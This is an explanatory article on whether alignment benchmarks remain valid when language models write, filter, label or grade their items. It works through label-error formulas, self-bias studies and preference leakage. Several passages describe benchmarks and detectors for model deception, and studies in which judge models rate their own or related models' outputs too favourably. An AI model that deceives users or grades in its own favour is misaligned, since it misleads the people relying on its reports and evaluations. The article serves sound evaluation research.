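# Validity of alignment benchmarks whose gold labels were produced by language models

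## How language models supply a benchmark's correct answers

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI models. Its builders give every model the same questions or tasks, score the responses and usually publish a ranking. Each question or task is an item, and the answer that the benchmark treats as correct is the item's gold label. In a test of school arithmetic, the gold label is a number that anyone can check. Alignment benchmarks test whether a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) behaves as people intend, for instance by telling the truth, refusing to help with harm or accepting correction. This is harder to define, and there is rarely an existing answer key, so benchmark builders often get the gold labels from another language model. A ranking meant to measure honesty may then partly reflect the tendencies of the model that produced the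 labels.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from papers published between 2018 and 2024. It treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the known answer. Exact matching was the most common metric, and 81.3% of the benchmarks used it at least in part. Model-generated items appeared in 31.2% of the benchmarks, and 17.1% used a model as a judge. Nearly half of the benchmarks that defined their phenomenon relied on a contested definition, and the review gives alignment concepts such as "harmlessness" as typical examples.

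Use of model judges has since grown quickly. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Before 2023, fewer than 1% used a model as a judge. In 2025, 46% did, and 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of that year's papers reported checking the model's judgments against people's.

### Why there is no answer key for deception

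To label a response as deceptive, someone has to establish what the model believed, and perhaps what it was trying to achieve, because a false statement may simply be a mistake. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as either deceptive or honest. They describe several obstacles. A misleading response may be a reflex left over from training, with no plan behind it. A model told to play a dishonest character may only be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so contradictory statements in two contexts may both be sincere. Their concern is strategic deception, where the model misleads someone to bring about some outcome. Labeling is easier for a benchmark that counts any knowing falsehood as deception, but its builders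 must still establish what the model "knew".

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how unstable such labels are. The researchers asked models questions neutrally, then again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a candidate lie. When they had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, review the candidates with full background information, about a quarter of the labels changed. The new labels often matched the researchers' own reading of random samples better than the old ones did, but the researchers still found it hard to trust even their best labels.

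Another reason to use language models as labellers is the time that human labelling takes. Hopkins and colleagues collected roughly 200,000 labelled examples. At two minutes each, one person would need more than three years of full-time work to read them. A fixed answer key needs labelling only once, but free-form responses need new verdicts for every model added to the ranking.

Two early papers gave researchers grounds for using language models to supply correct answers. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) used language models to write 154 datasets of test questions, together with the answers that would reveal a given behaviour. Crowd workers agreed with 90 to 100% of the labels. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 as a judge of chatbot answers, on the ground that human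 evaluation is "exceptionally slow and costly". On 80 questions and six models, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%.

Those experts chose the answer they preferred. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their study largely neglected safety, and expected that the method could be extended to honesty and harmlessness by changing the prompt. Alignment benchmarks have since extended it this way, but the 85% figure is not evidence that the method works for those qualities.

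### Four jobs for a model

A language model can write a benchmark's items, select or filter them, label or verify them, and grade the responses. Builders combine these jobs in different ways, and the damage a mistake does depends on the job in which it occurs.

Whoever writes a benchmark's scenarios decides which situations the tested models will face. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models mislead people in software work, a language model wrote the scenarios and people selected only from its drafts. The model drafted 20 outlines for each of six stages of software development, and people kept ten per stage. The model then turned each remaining outline into two scenarios, one with requirements that nobody could meet and one with an open request to deceive, and people again chose among its drafts. Finally, the model added versions with a reward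 or with pressure. After translation, the benchmark had 720 items.

Filtering means deciding which items stay. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied filtering on grammar tests, where each item is a pair of sentences, one of which is supposed to be acceptable. They had three models check pairs that human judges had already checked. On the English set, models asked to pick the better sentence agreed with the human majority on about 94 to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. Yet they caught only 9 to 20% of the pairs whose intended label the human judges did not support, while a single human judge caught 47%. Judging grammar is very different from judging deception, but high agreement and poor detection can occur together wherever most labels are right to begin with.

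A model labels an item by stating the correct answer, or verifies it by confirming an answer that somebody has proposed. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, used models to generate and verify its items. One of its authors then audited 420 items without seeing the automated labels, and agreed with about 90% of them. Nearly all the disagreements occurred because a model's answer was extracted incorrectly from its response, and only one was a labelling error.

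The fourth job is grading, in which a model reads a response and gives a verdict on it. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends model judges for items whose answers a program cannot check. It recommends giving the judge a detailed rubric, a set of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each, and validating the judge against human judgments on a representative sample.

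A model that grades responses is also labelling them when its verdict is the only record of the right answer. If a key gives "Canberra" and the response is a paragraph ending in "Canberra", the judge is only matching, and anyone can check its work against the key. An answer key is not enough to label a response as deceptive, however. In *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), the judge, GPT-5-Nano, received the question, the evaluated model's reasoning, its final answer and the dataset's correct answer. Under the paper's rubric, a wrong answer alone does not establish deception, so the judge's verdict was the gold label. The term "labelling model" therefore includes judge models as well as models that write or confirm an answer key. An "evaluated model" is one that the benchmark scores and ranks.

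A benchmark's judge and some of the models it grades can come from the same company. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, built an alignment benchmark of 904 scenarios, some hand-written and some drafted with Bloom and Petri, two Anthropic tools for automated behavioural testing. People reviewed the machine-written scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, then graded 24 models, including itself and two other Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first and Claude Opus 4.5 second. The ranking alone cannot distinguish good behaviour from label circularity, in which a score partly measures agreement with a model related to the one being scored. Petrova and Burden report negligible bias when Claude judges Claude, and the two models may well deserve their places.

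### A running example

In a hypothetical benchmark, five models, A to E, each respond to the same 200 scenarios, which gives 1,000 transcripts. A labelling model, L, marks each transcript "deceptive" or "not deceptive". A model's score is the share of its transcripts that L marks deceptive, and the lowest score ranks first. A and B belong to L's model family, which means they have the same developer or base model as L, and so share training data or methods with it. C, D and E are outside that family.

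Now suppose that people also read all 1,000 transcripts and find 50 violations. L finds 25 of those and flags 25 other transcripts that people consider honest. A real human audit, which compares model-made labels with people's labels, would normally cover only a sample.

| | People: deceptive | People: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| L: deceptive | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| L: not | 25 | 925 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

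Percent agreement is the share of transcripts on which the two verdicts match, which here is 25 plus 925 out of 1,000, or 95%. If the people are right, the label error rate, meaning the share of items with a wrong gold label, is 5%. These figures alone are not reassuring, because a labeller that never flags anything would also agree with people 95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much agreement chance would produce. L and the people each flag 5% of transcripts. If they did so independently, both would flag the same transcript 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and both would pass it 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so chance agreement is 90.5%. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

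kappa = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The labeller that never flags anything scores exactly 0.

Precision and recall describe the errors more directly. Precision is the share of L's flags that people confirm, here 25 of 50. Recall is the share of the violations identified by people that L also flags, again 25 of 50. Both are 50% in this example, but they can differ. If L had flagged only the 25 cases that people confirmed, precision would be 100% and recall would still be 50%. Some papers combine the two as F1, their harmonic mean. Asad and colleagues, for instance, report an F1 of 0.916 for their judge's deception verdicts, measured against human annotations.

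A model judge can agree with human annotators on most items and still have a low kappa. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) compared two model judges with human annotators on 130 short texts, all but eight of which the annotators had marked "yes". Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the annotators on 96.2% of the texts and GPT-5 on 93.8%, but their kappas were 0.69 and 0.18. Claude caught six of the eight exceptions and GPT-5 caught one. GPT-5 would have had the same agreement rate if it had answered "yes" for every text. Eight cases are too few to estimate either judge's recall precisely.

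Rankings and verdicts on a scale need other measures. Spearman correlation compares two rankings by how far each entry moves between them. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of entries and d is each entry's change in rank. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of entries that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the number that appear in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Both measures range from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

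Petrova and Burden report a Spearman correlation of 0.75 between their judge and people across 50 individual conversations. This measures how closely the judge and people agree on which conversations are worse, not how closely they agree on the ranking of the 24 models.

### Is the label right, is the score right, is the ranking right?

A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. We can complete the running example in two ways that both fit the table above. In the first, L misses half of each model's violations and falsely accuses that model of an equal number. In the second, most of the violations L misses are by A and B, and all its false accusations are against the other three models.

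| Model | Violations found by people | Flags by L, errors spread evenly | Flags by L, errors concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (L's family) | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| B (L's family) | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| E | 10 | 10 | 16 |

When the errors are spread evenly, every score and the ranking are exact even though half of L's flags are wrong. When the errors are concentrated, A and B rise from the bottom two places to the top two, and the two rankings have a Kendall's tau of −0.2 and a Spearman correlation of −0.5. Agreement is still 95% and kappa is still 0.47, because neither statistic depends on which model's transcripts are mislabeled. A model's tendency to overrate its own output or that of related models could cause this pattern, but other causes could produce the same table.

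Scores can also be inaccurate even when the ranking of models barely changes. When Tang and Qu removed every sentence pair that their main model filter had flagged, average accuracy rose by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of pairs at random had no effect. The filter had discarded many sound items that language models tend to fail. But the order of the ten evaluated models hardly changed, with at most two of the 45 pairs of models switching order. The difference was smaller in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of obscure knowledge. Its judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, scored four models an average of 1.44 percentage points higher than human annotators did, but ranked them the same. The judge was one of the four, and its own score rose the most, by two points, though with so few models and such small differences, that could be chance.

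Labelling errors are most likely to change a ranking where models score close together. Suppose people find 10 violations among one model's 200 transcripts and 11 among another's. If a language model labels the same transcripts, wrongly flags one from the first model and misses one violation by the second, the ranking reverses, although 398 of the 400 labels are correct and each score is off by only half a percentage point. Close scores are common on real leaderboards. In Petrova and Burden's results, the models in places 6 to 18 span 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and the gaps between adjacent models are often within measurement uncertainty.

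## Finding out which models wrote, selected and labelled the items

In the running example, L's errors could move the related models A and B from the bottom of the ranking to the top without changing agreement or kappa. A builder who wants to check a real benchmark for this pattern first has to know which evaluated models are related to the models that helped make the benchmark.

### A table of who did what

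A provenance table has one row each for writing, filtering, labelling and manually reviewing the items. Each row lists the exact model version or the people who did the work, along with any evaluated models from the same family. The version matters because a name such as "GPT" or "Claude" covers models released years apart, and other people may add new models to the ranking long after its builders have stopped maintaining it.

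So far the running example has only a labeller. Suppose L also drafted the scenarios, and D then removed the drafts it classified as unrealistic.

| Job | Who did it | Related evaluated models |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the scenarios | L | A, B |
| Filtering | D | D itself |
| Labelling the transcripts | L | A, B |
| Human review | People read all 1,000 transcripts, but L's labels stand | None |

A and B could now benefit from both L's choice of scenarios and its labels. D could benefit if it tended to rate scenarios as unrealistic when it would have behaved badly in them. The human review would not remove these advantages, because the benchmark still publishes L's labels.

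A real case is harder to fill in. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell better research reports from worse ones. Some of the 19 models it evaluates are chat models acting as judges. Others are reward models, which developers train to score responses and then use as a stand-in for human preferences when training other models. Each of the 331 items is a set of two to four reports on the same question, and the gold label is their ranking by quality. The questions and scoring methods come from two earlier benchmarks, DeepResearch Bench and ResearcherBench.

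| Job | Who did it | Evaluated models from the same developers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the reports | Systems from 19 families, including Google's, OpenAI's and Moonshot's | At least Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2-Instruct |
| Writing the scoring criteria | Gemini-2.5-Pro for DeepResearch Bench; Claude-3.7-Sonnet and people for ResearcherBench | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
| Filtering | Rules on length and score gaps, plus a check that scores were consistent, with K2-Thinking as second scorer for ResearcherBench | Kimi-K2-Instruct |
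| Labelling | Gemini-2.5-Pro and o3-mini; GPT-4.1 at an early stage for some items | Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-4.1 |
| Human review | Three annotators per task, all with a PhD or studying for one | None |

The paper itself raises the problem of label circularity and gives three answers.

Neither of the two main judges, Gemini-2.5-Pro and o3-mini, is among the evaluated models, and of those models only GPT-4.1 had even a partial role in labelling. This stops the main judges from being marked against their own answers, but an evaluated model can still come from the same family as a judge. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Kimi-K2-Instruct also have close relatives in the table. On the two-report items, GPT-4.1, Kimi-K2-Instruct and Gemini-2.5-Flash took the top three places, and Gemini-2.5-Flash came first overall, about a point ahead of two Qwen models. At most, these results suggest that having a relative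 among the labellers raises a model's score. GPT-4.1 fell to eleventh when the task was to pick the best of three reports, so any advantage was not consistent.

The best of the three answers is that people verified every label. The annotators ranked the reports independently, agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion, and discarded the cases they could not settle. But they also removed items on which their judgment completely contradicted the model's, which affects scores differently from correcting the labels. Suppose a judge orders 10 of 100 pairs wrongly, and a related evaluated model repeats 8 of those mistakes. If people correct the 10 labels, the related model loses credit for those 8 pairs and gains it for the other 2, so its score falls by 6 points. If they delete the 10 pairs instead, the 8 mistakes do not count against it.

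The paper's last answer is that the sequence classifiers, reward models that output a score and no text, share no architecture or training data with the judges, and that their relative order is consistent across the sets of two, three and four reports. The order is only roughly consistent, because ArmoRM, one of the nine classifiers, is eighth on pairs and fourth at picking the best of three. Even a perfectly stable order would not help much, because the same judges labelled all the sets, and the order among the classifiers does not show whether Gemini-2.5-Flash scores too high relative to them.

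### How a writer can favour itself when every label is right

A model that writes test questions tends to write about what it knows, in wording it handles well. It may then do better on those questions than on a fair sample of the subject, even if every answer in the key is correct. An alignment benchmark could have the same problem. If L drafts scenarios about temptations that its developer trained it to resist, A and B may behave well in nearly all of them, and the verdicts on their transcripts may be accurate. A and B would still rank too high, because the scenarios leave out the situations in which they behave badly.

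In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this advantage comes from the questions and how much from wrong answers in the key. They had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each generate one benchmark in mathematics and one in language understanding, and tested all seven models on every benchmark. Because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, they calculated a relative score by dividing each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models. A model's self-bias is its relative score on its own benchmark minus its relative score on an existing benchmark with human labels (MATH or MMLU-Pro). For example, a model with a self-bias of 0.10 that matches the average on the human-labelled benchmark scores 10% above the average on its own.

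They then changed one part of the human benchmark at a time. To isolate language style, they had the model rephrase the human questions and kept the human labels. To isolate question domain, they had the model supply the questions but took the rephrasing and the labels from other sources. To isolate wrong labels, they had the model answer the human questions and used its answers as the gold labels.

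| | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Total self-bias | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| From language style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| From question domain | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| From wrong labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The parts due to wrong labels, style and domain add up to more than the total, so they overlap. Wrong labels account for 67% of the sum in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, because a model that mislabels a question often gives the same wrong answer when taking the test. Style and domain account for less, but their effects remain even when every label is correct.

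The split between domain effects and label effects is less certain than it looks from the figures. Human labelling was impractical on this scale, so the researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of human labellers to measure the effect of question domain. Two of the seven models that wrote items, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, are also from OpenAI. If o3-mini makes the same mistakes as they do, part of the measured domain effect is really a label effect. The human benchmarks are not a neutral baseline either, because some models had probably seen MATH or MMLU-Pro in training, which raises their scores there and makes their self-bias look smaller or even negative.

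Yuan and colleagues also propose a remedy: using several models to write the benchmark, so that each model's habits are diluted. The models pool their lists of topics, rephrase one another's questions and reconsider their labels after seeing the others' answers and reasoning. The final benchmark takes more items from models whose results agree with the combined results. This brought self-bias close to zero and raised the average correlation with scores on the human benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. The method is most useful where answers can be checked, as in mathematics. For a deception benchmark, models could still pool topics and rephrase questions, but comparing their answers would not settle whether a transcript is deceptive.

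Open-ended tasks add a second way for a benchmark to favour the model that wrote it, because that model may also grade the responses. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, tried to separate the two effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with little training data (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo), and all three then translated every text into English. In one condition, an independent program, MetricX-QE, graded the translations, so only the choice of texts could favour the model that wrote them. In the other, that model also graded the translations.

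The researchers turned the grades into ranks from 1 to 3 for each text. A model's self-bias is the average rank it gets on its own benchmark minus the average rank it gets on the other two. Because rank 1 is best, a negative number means the model favours itself.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Model writes the texts and grades | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
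| First figure as a share of the second | 48% | 81% | 17% |

Each model ranked itself first when it did both jobs. Claude ranked last of the three on the Gemini and GPT benchmarks but first on its own, with an average rank of 1.12. The three benchmarks cannot all be right, since each has a different winner, but the other models' rankings are only a proxy for true quality because they are biased too.

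The shares in the last row are rough because the two effects are not additive. In an earlier version of the paper, GPT-4.1 favoured itself more when it only graded translations of human-written texts (−0.443) than when it also wrote the texts.

Part of the writing effect seems to come from repetition. The prompt asked for varied topics, lengths and styles, yet each model's texts resembled one another more than the other models' texts, even across topics. The repetition was severe enough to count as a breakdown in 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT's, and a model translated its own broken text better than the other models did. Choosing the most varied texts reduced Gemini's bias but made little difference for GPT-4.1 or Claude. When the models wrote in English for translation into the other languages, the writing effect was close to zero, between −0.076 and 0.054. A benchmark written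 in fluent English may therefore have much less of this problem than the table suggests. But the study did not include scenarios about honesty or harm, where a model's blind spots may have little to do with fluency.

### A near-zero result

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no advantage for models from the writer's family. Its system, ATAD, generates puzzles in which something is wrong with a passage, such as a sentence that contradicts the rest. One model acts as Teacher and writes a puzzle, another acts as Orchestrator and rejects flawed ones, and a third acts as Student and tries to solve it. If the Student succeeds, the Teacher writes a harder version; otherwise, the puzzle enters the benchmark. In the main experiment, one model played all three roles. The researchers ran this setup separately with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, Claude-3.5-Sonnet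 and LLaMA-3.3-70B. Each produced 700 puzzles, which twelve models then tried to solve.

The paper's "Bias Index" is the average accuracy of the writer's family on its own benchmark, minus the average accuracy of all the other models. The published values run from −0.57 to 2.00 percentage points, but applying the formula to the accuracies in the same paper gives much larger numbers, shown in the second column below.

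| Writer's family | Published index | Index recalculated from the accuracies | Recalculated index, minus the family's average lead on the other three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | −0.53 | +13.9 | +6.4 |
| Gemini | −0.24 | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Claude | +2.00 | −9.1 | −3.0 |
| LLaMA | −0.57 | +4.3 | +7.3 |

Even when calculated correctly, the index does not separate favouritism from ability. The Gemini and Claude families each include a model that did badly on every benchmark. Gemini-1.5-Flash averaged 25% and Claude-3.5-Haiku 20%, while most of the other models scored between 53% and 60%. The last column allows for this by comparing each family's performance on its own benchmark with its usual performance. Two of the four families do better on their own benchmark. This supports the paper's conclusion that no general family advantage appears, but it does not show that the effect is near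 zero for each family.

Three differences between ATAD and the other two studies could explain the mixed result. The Orchestrator may remove puzzles with wrong answers, which were the main source of self-bias in *SILENCER*. ATAD's puzzles are also in English, and Xu and colleagues found little writing effect in English. Finally, ATAD favors puzzles that the writing model fails, which works against any advantage the model has as a writer. The paper's figures fit this last explanation. GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3-70B each had the highest accuracy of all twelve models on their own benchmark when tested on the original puzzles, before the Teacher made them harder, but neither did on the final puzzles.

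### How selecting hard items penalises the models that selected them

Builders often keep only items that current models get wrong, because a test that every model passes cannot rank them. This is unfair to the models used for the selection. Suppose X and Y are equally good, and each fails 300 of 1,000 draft items, independently of the other. If the builders keep the 300 items that X failed, X scores 0% and Y scores 70%. In practice, the gap would be smaller, because X might pass some items on a second attempt and Y would share some of X's weaknesses. Models related to X would probably share more of those weaknesses, so their scores would fall more than Y's.

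One of ATAD's side experiments may show this penalty. Yoa and colleagues gave the three roles to different families, with Gemini-2.0-Flash as the only Student. Its average accuracy was 54.6%, compared with 58.9% when each family built its own benchmark. This was the largest drop among the seven models they compared, and it moved Gemini-2.0-Flash from first to third. The Teacher changed too, so the Student's role may not fully explain the drop.

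*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) measured the penalty directly, in a benchmark where people wrote and labelled every item. For each of 30 languages, three linguists wrote sentences, some correct and some with a grammatical error, and the evaluated model has to tell which are which. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five models misjudged it: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. Two other linguists checked each sentence and its label, and about 83% passed. The builders then chose the 100 hardest for each language, half with errors and half without.

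They checked how a family would score if its own model had not been on the panel. For Meta, they kept only the sentences that had fooled at least two of the other four models, since those would have qualified without Llama 4 Maverick. They then scored every model again on this smaller set. Because the smaller set is easier for all models, they compared the average change for Meta's models with that for all the others. They did the same for each family on the panel, and between 2,196 and 2,405 of the 3,000 sentences remained each time.

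| Family | Panel model | Gain relative to other families |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | +0.113 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1 | +0.069 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast | +0.068 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | +0.022 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | −0.014 |

The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 equivalent to guessing. The best model on the whole benchmark scored only 0.36, so a penalty of 0.07 to 0.11 could easily change a model's rank. The gain also extends to models that were never on the panel. xAI's panel model, Grok 4.1 Fast, is not in the ranking, so xAI's gain comes entirely from Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3. With their panel models excluded, Meta's gain is 0.116 and DeepSeek's is 0.058.

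Scores for the Google and OpenAI models barely changed, so models from the same family do not reliably share weaknesses. Burkert and colleagues conclude that the scores of the strongest models, which come mostly from those two families, do not depend on the makeup of the panel. The check is limited because it uses only the sentences in the final set, not all those the linguists wrote, and it cannot undo any effect of using Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to break ties between equally hard sentences.

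The same check would work for an alignment benchmark that keeps only scenarios in which some models misbehaved, but only if the builders recorded which models misbehaved in each draft scenario. A general statement such as "We used several models to find hard cases" doesn't give enough detail to repeat the calculation.

Filtering can also favour a model, as D's filter might in the running example. If a builder drops the items on which a model disagrees with the proposed label, this removes some of the model's failures and raises its score. Readers of a provenance table therefore need to know whether the builder kept or discarded the items that the filtering model failed, because keeping them lowers that model's score.

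### Relationships that the names do not show

Developers often train a new model on responses written by another model because this is cheaper than paying people. The new model may pick up that model's style, format and recurring phrases. If the model that wrote the training data later acts as a judge, it may reward the new model for these features. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and studied this problem in *Preference Leakage*. In the running example, C and L have different developers, but if C's developer trained it on L's responses, C belongs in the table next to A and B.

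The paper distinguishes three ways in which the model that wrote the training data can be related to the judge:

- **Same model.** One model wrote the training data and judges the result.
- **Inheritance.** Developers made one of the two by further training the other, or by training a new model on the other's outputs.
- **Same family.** The two are different versions or sizes from one line, such as two GPT models, and share much of their design and early training data.

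The main experiment covers the "same model" case. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction training because that training might have included another model's outputs. They then compared the trained models in pairs on two sets of questions, using the models that had written the training answers as judges.

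The preference leakage score measures how much teacher models favour their own students when judging. For each student, it is the percentage by which the student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds the average of its win rates under the two teachers. The final score is the mean over both students. If a student wins 60% of its comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the average is 50% and the excess is 20%.

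| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B and Gemini-1.5-flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3-70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

At a score of 27.9%, a student that won 50% of comparisons on average would win 64% when judged by its own teacher and 36% when judged by the other, so the choice of judge could reverse the result.

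However, all the large scores involve Gemini-1.5-flash. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3-70B show that these two judges gave similar verdicts on each other's students. This could be because neither judge favours either student or because both favour the same one, and the score cannot distinguish between these explanations. Li and colleagues also report that leakage increases with the closeness of the relationship and the proportion of model-written training data, and is strongest in the smallest students. It mainly affects subjective questions, which is a problem for alignment benchmarks because many of their labels are matters of judgment.

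A builder can rarely trace these relationships in full, because most developers do not disclose their training data. A model's name sometimes indicates them. DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of the seven writers in *SILENCER*, belongs with both the DeepSeek and Qwen families, because DeepSeek built it on a Qwen model and trained it on outputs from its own model. Where neither the name nor the documentation helps, the entry should be "unknown", because a blank cell would suggest that somebody had checked and found no connection. The lack of disclosure also weakens the third answer in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, since it is hard to establish that a reward model shares no training data with Gemini-2.5-Pro or o3-mini when their developers do not publish what they used.

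### What human review has to cover

"Reviewed by people" in a provenance table can mean very different things. Crowd workers reviewed the model-written datasets that Perez and colleagues released in 2022 and agreed with the great majority of the labels. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* (2024), an Alignment Forum post from the research training programme MATS, described an audit of the same collection, including the human-written questions that came with it.

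The auditors found basic faults, including missing questions or answer choices, invented facts, stray text and answer choices that hinted at the expected answer. Some questions were useless for ranking models because they could not draw different responses from them. Models also responded very differently to human-written and model-written questions in the same category. The two groups of questions formed clearly separate clusters when the auditors compared their sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Questions in one category, such as a kind of undesirable behaviour, may therefore have measured different things depending on whether a person or a model wrote them.

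These findings are consistent with the crowd workers' judgments. A question can be labelled correctly even if one answer choice gives away which response will pass, and a model can then pass by using that hint. A reviewer who only checks labels will approve the question. The audit also depends on model judgments, since *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* used a language model to grade question quality. But a person can confirm without a model that an answer choice is missing, and some of the faults were in questions that people had written.

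## How wrong labels change scores and rankings

A provenance table shows which evaluated models could gain from wrong labels, but not how much they gain. That depends on how many labels are wrong and on how often each model gives the same wrong answer as the label (its error copying rate). A model can "copy" an error without having seen the label, because models that learned from similar text can make the same mistakes.

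### A formula for the measured score

With a fixed answer key, let e be the label error rate, r the model's accuracy on correctly labelled items and c its error copying rate. The model earns credit for right answers where the label is right and for copied mistakes where the label is wrong:

measured score = (1 − e)r + ec

Suppose L writes the key for 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 100 of them wrong, so e is 0.10. Two new models answer the questions, P, which is unrelated to L, and Q, which comes from L's family. P has an r of 0.90 and a c of 0.40, and Q has an r of 0.87 and a c of 0.75.

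| | P (unrelated to L) | Q (L's family) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 900 correctly labelled questions | 810 | 783 |
| Copied mistakes on the 100 wrongly labelled questions | 40 | 75 |
| **Measured score** | **0.850** | **0.858** |
| Right answers on the 100 wrongly labelled questions | 60 | 25 |
| **True accuracy** | **0.870** | **0.808** |

Q ranks first, although P is better on both groups of questions and more than six points better overall. P falls below Q whenever

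e(cQ − cP) > (1 − e)(rP − rQ)

The left side is the credit Q gains from copying more mistakes, here 0.035. The right side is P's lead on the correctly labelled questions, here 0.027. If r and c stay the same, the order flips once about 7.9% of the labels are wrong. If P's accuracy on the correctly labelled questions were only one point higher than Q's, the order would flip at 2.8%.

### The ceiling on models better than the labeller

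A perfect model has r = 1 and c = 0, so it scores 1 − e, or 0.90 in this example. An exact copy of L has r = 1 and c = 1, so it scores 1, even though it is right only 90% of the time.

Any model that is more accurate than the labeller faces a similar limit. If a model is right on 95% of the questions and the labels are right on 90%, the two must differ on at least 5%, so the model cannot score above 95%. Once a model is more accurate than the labeller, its highest possible score falls as it improves. A benchmark that keeps an old model's labels can therefore make newer models seem to level off or get worse while they are still improving.

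### Measured copying rates

Wrong labels were changing model rankings before language models were used for labelling. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten widely used test sets for wrong labels and had crowd workers check the candidates. They compared 34 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking, because only about 3% of the images had a wrong label that the workers could correct. On those images alone, where a model matched the original label only by repeating the error, the order nearly reversed. NASNet ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while ResNet-18 went from last to first.

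The researchers also removed correctly labelled images to test the effect of a higher error rate. At a rate of about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 in true accuracy, but larger models still tended to score higher on the original labels.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looked for the same problem in seven benchmarks for language models and reward models. Land and Bikel used the responses of 114 models to estimate each model's ability, then flagged the items on which stronger models were less likely to match the label. They flagged 5% of the items overall. In RewardBench 2, they flagged 10% of the factuality items, which two model judges had labelled, and 7% of the safety items, which GPT-4o had labelled, with people checking about half of them.

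The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, agreeing with 40 percentage points more of them raises a model's score by two points. Land and Bikel suspect that the model's training data included benchmark items, or that its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmarks, but they could not test either explanation.

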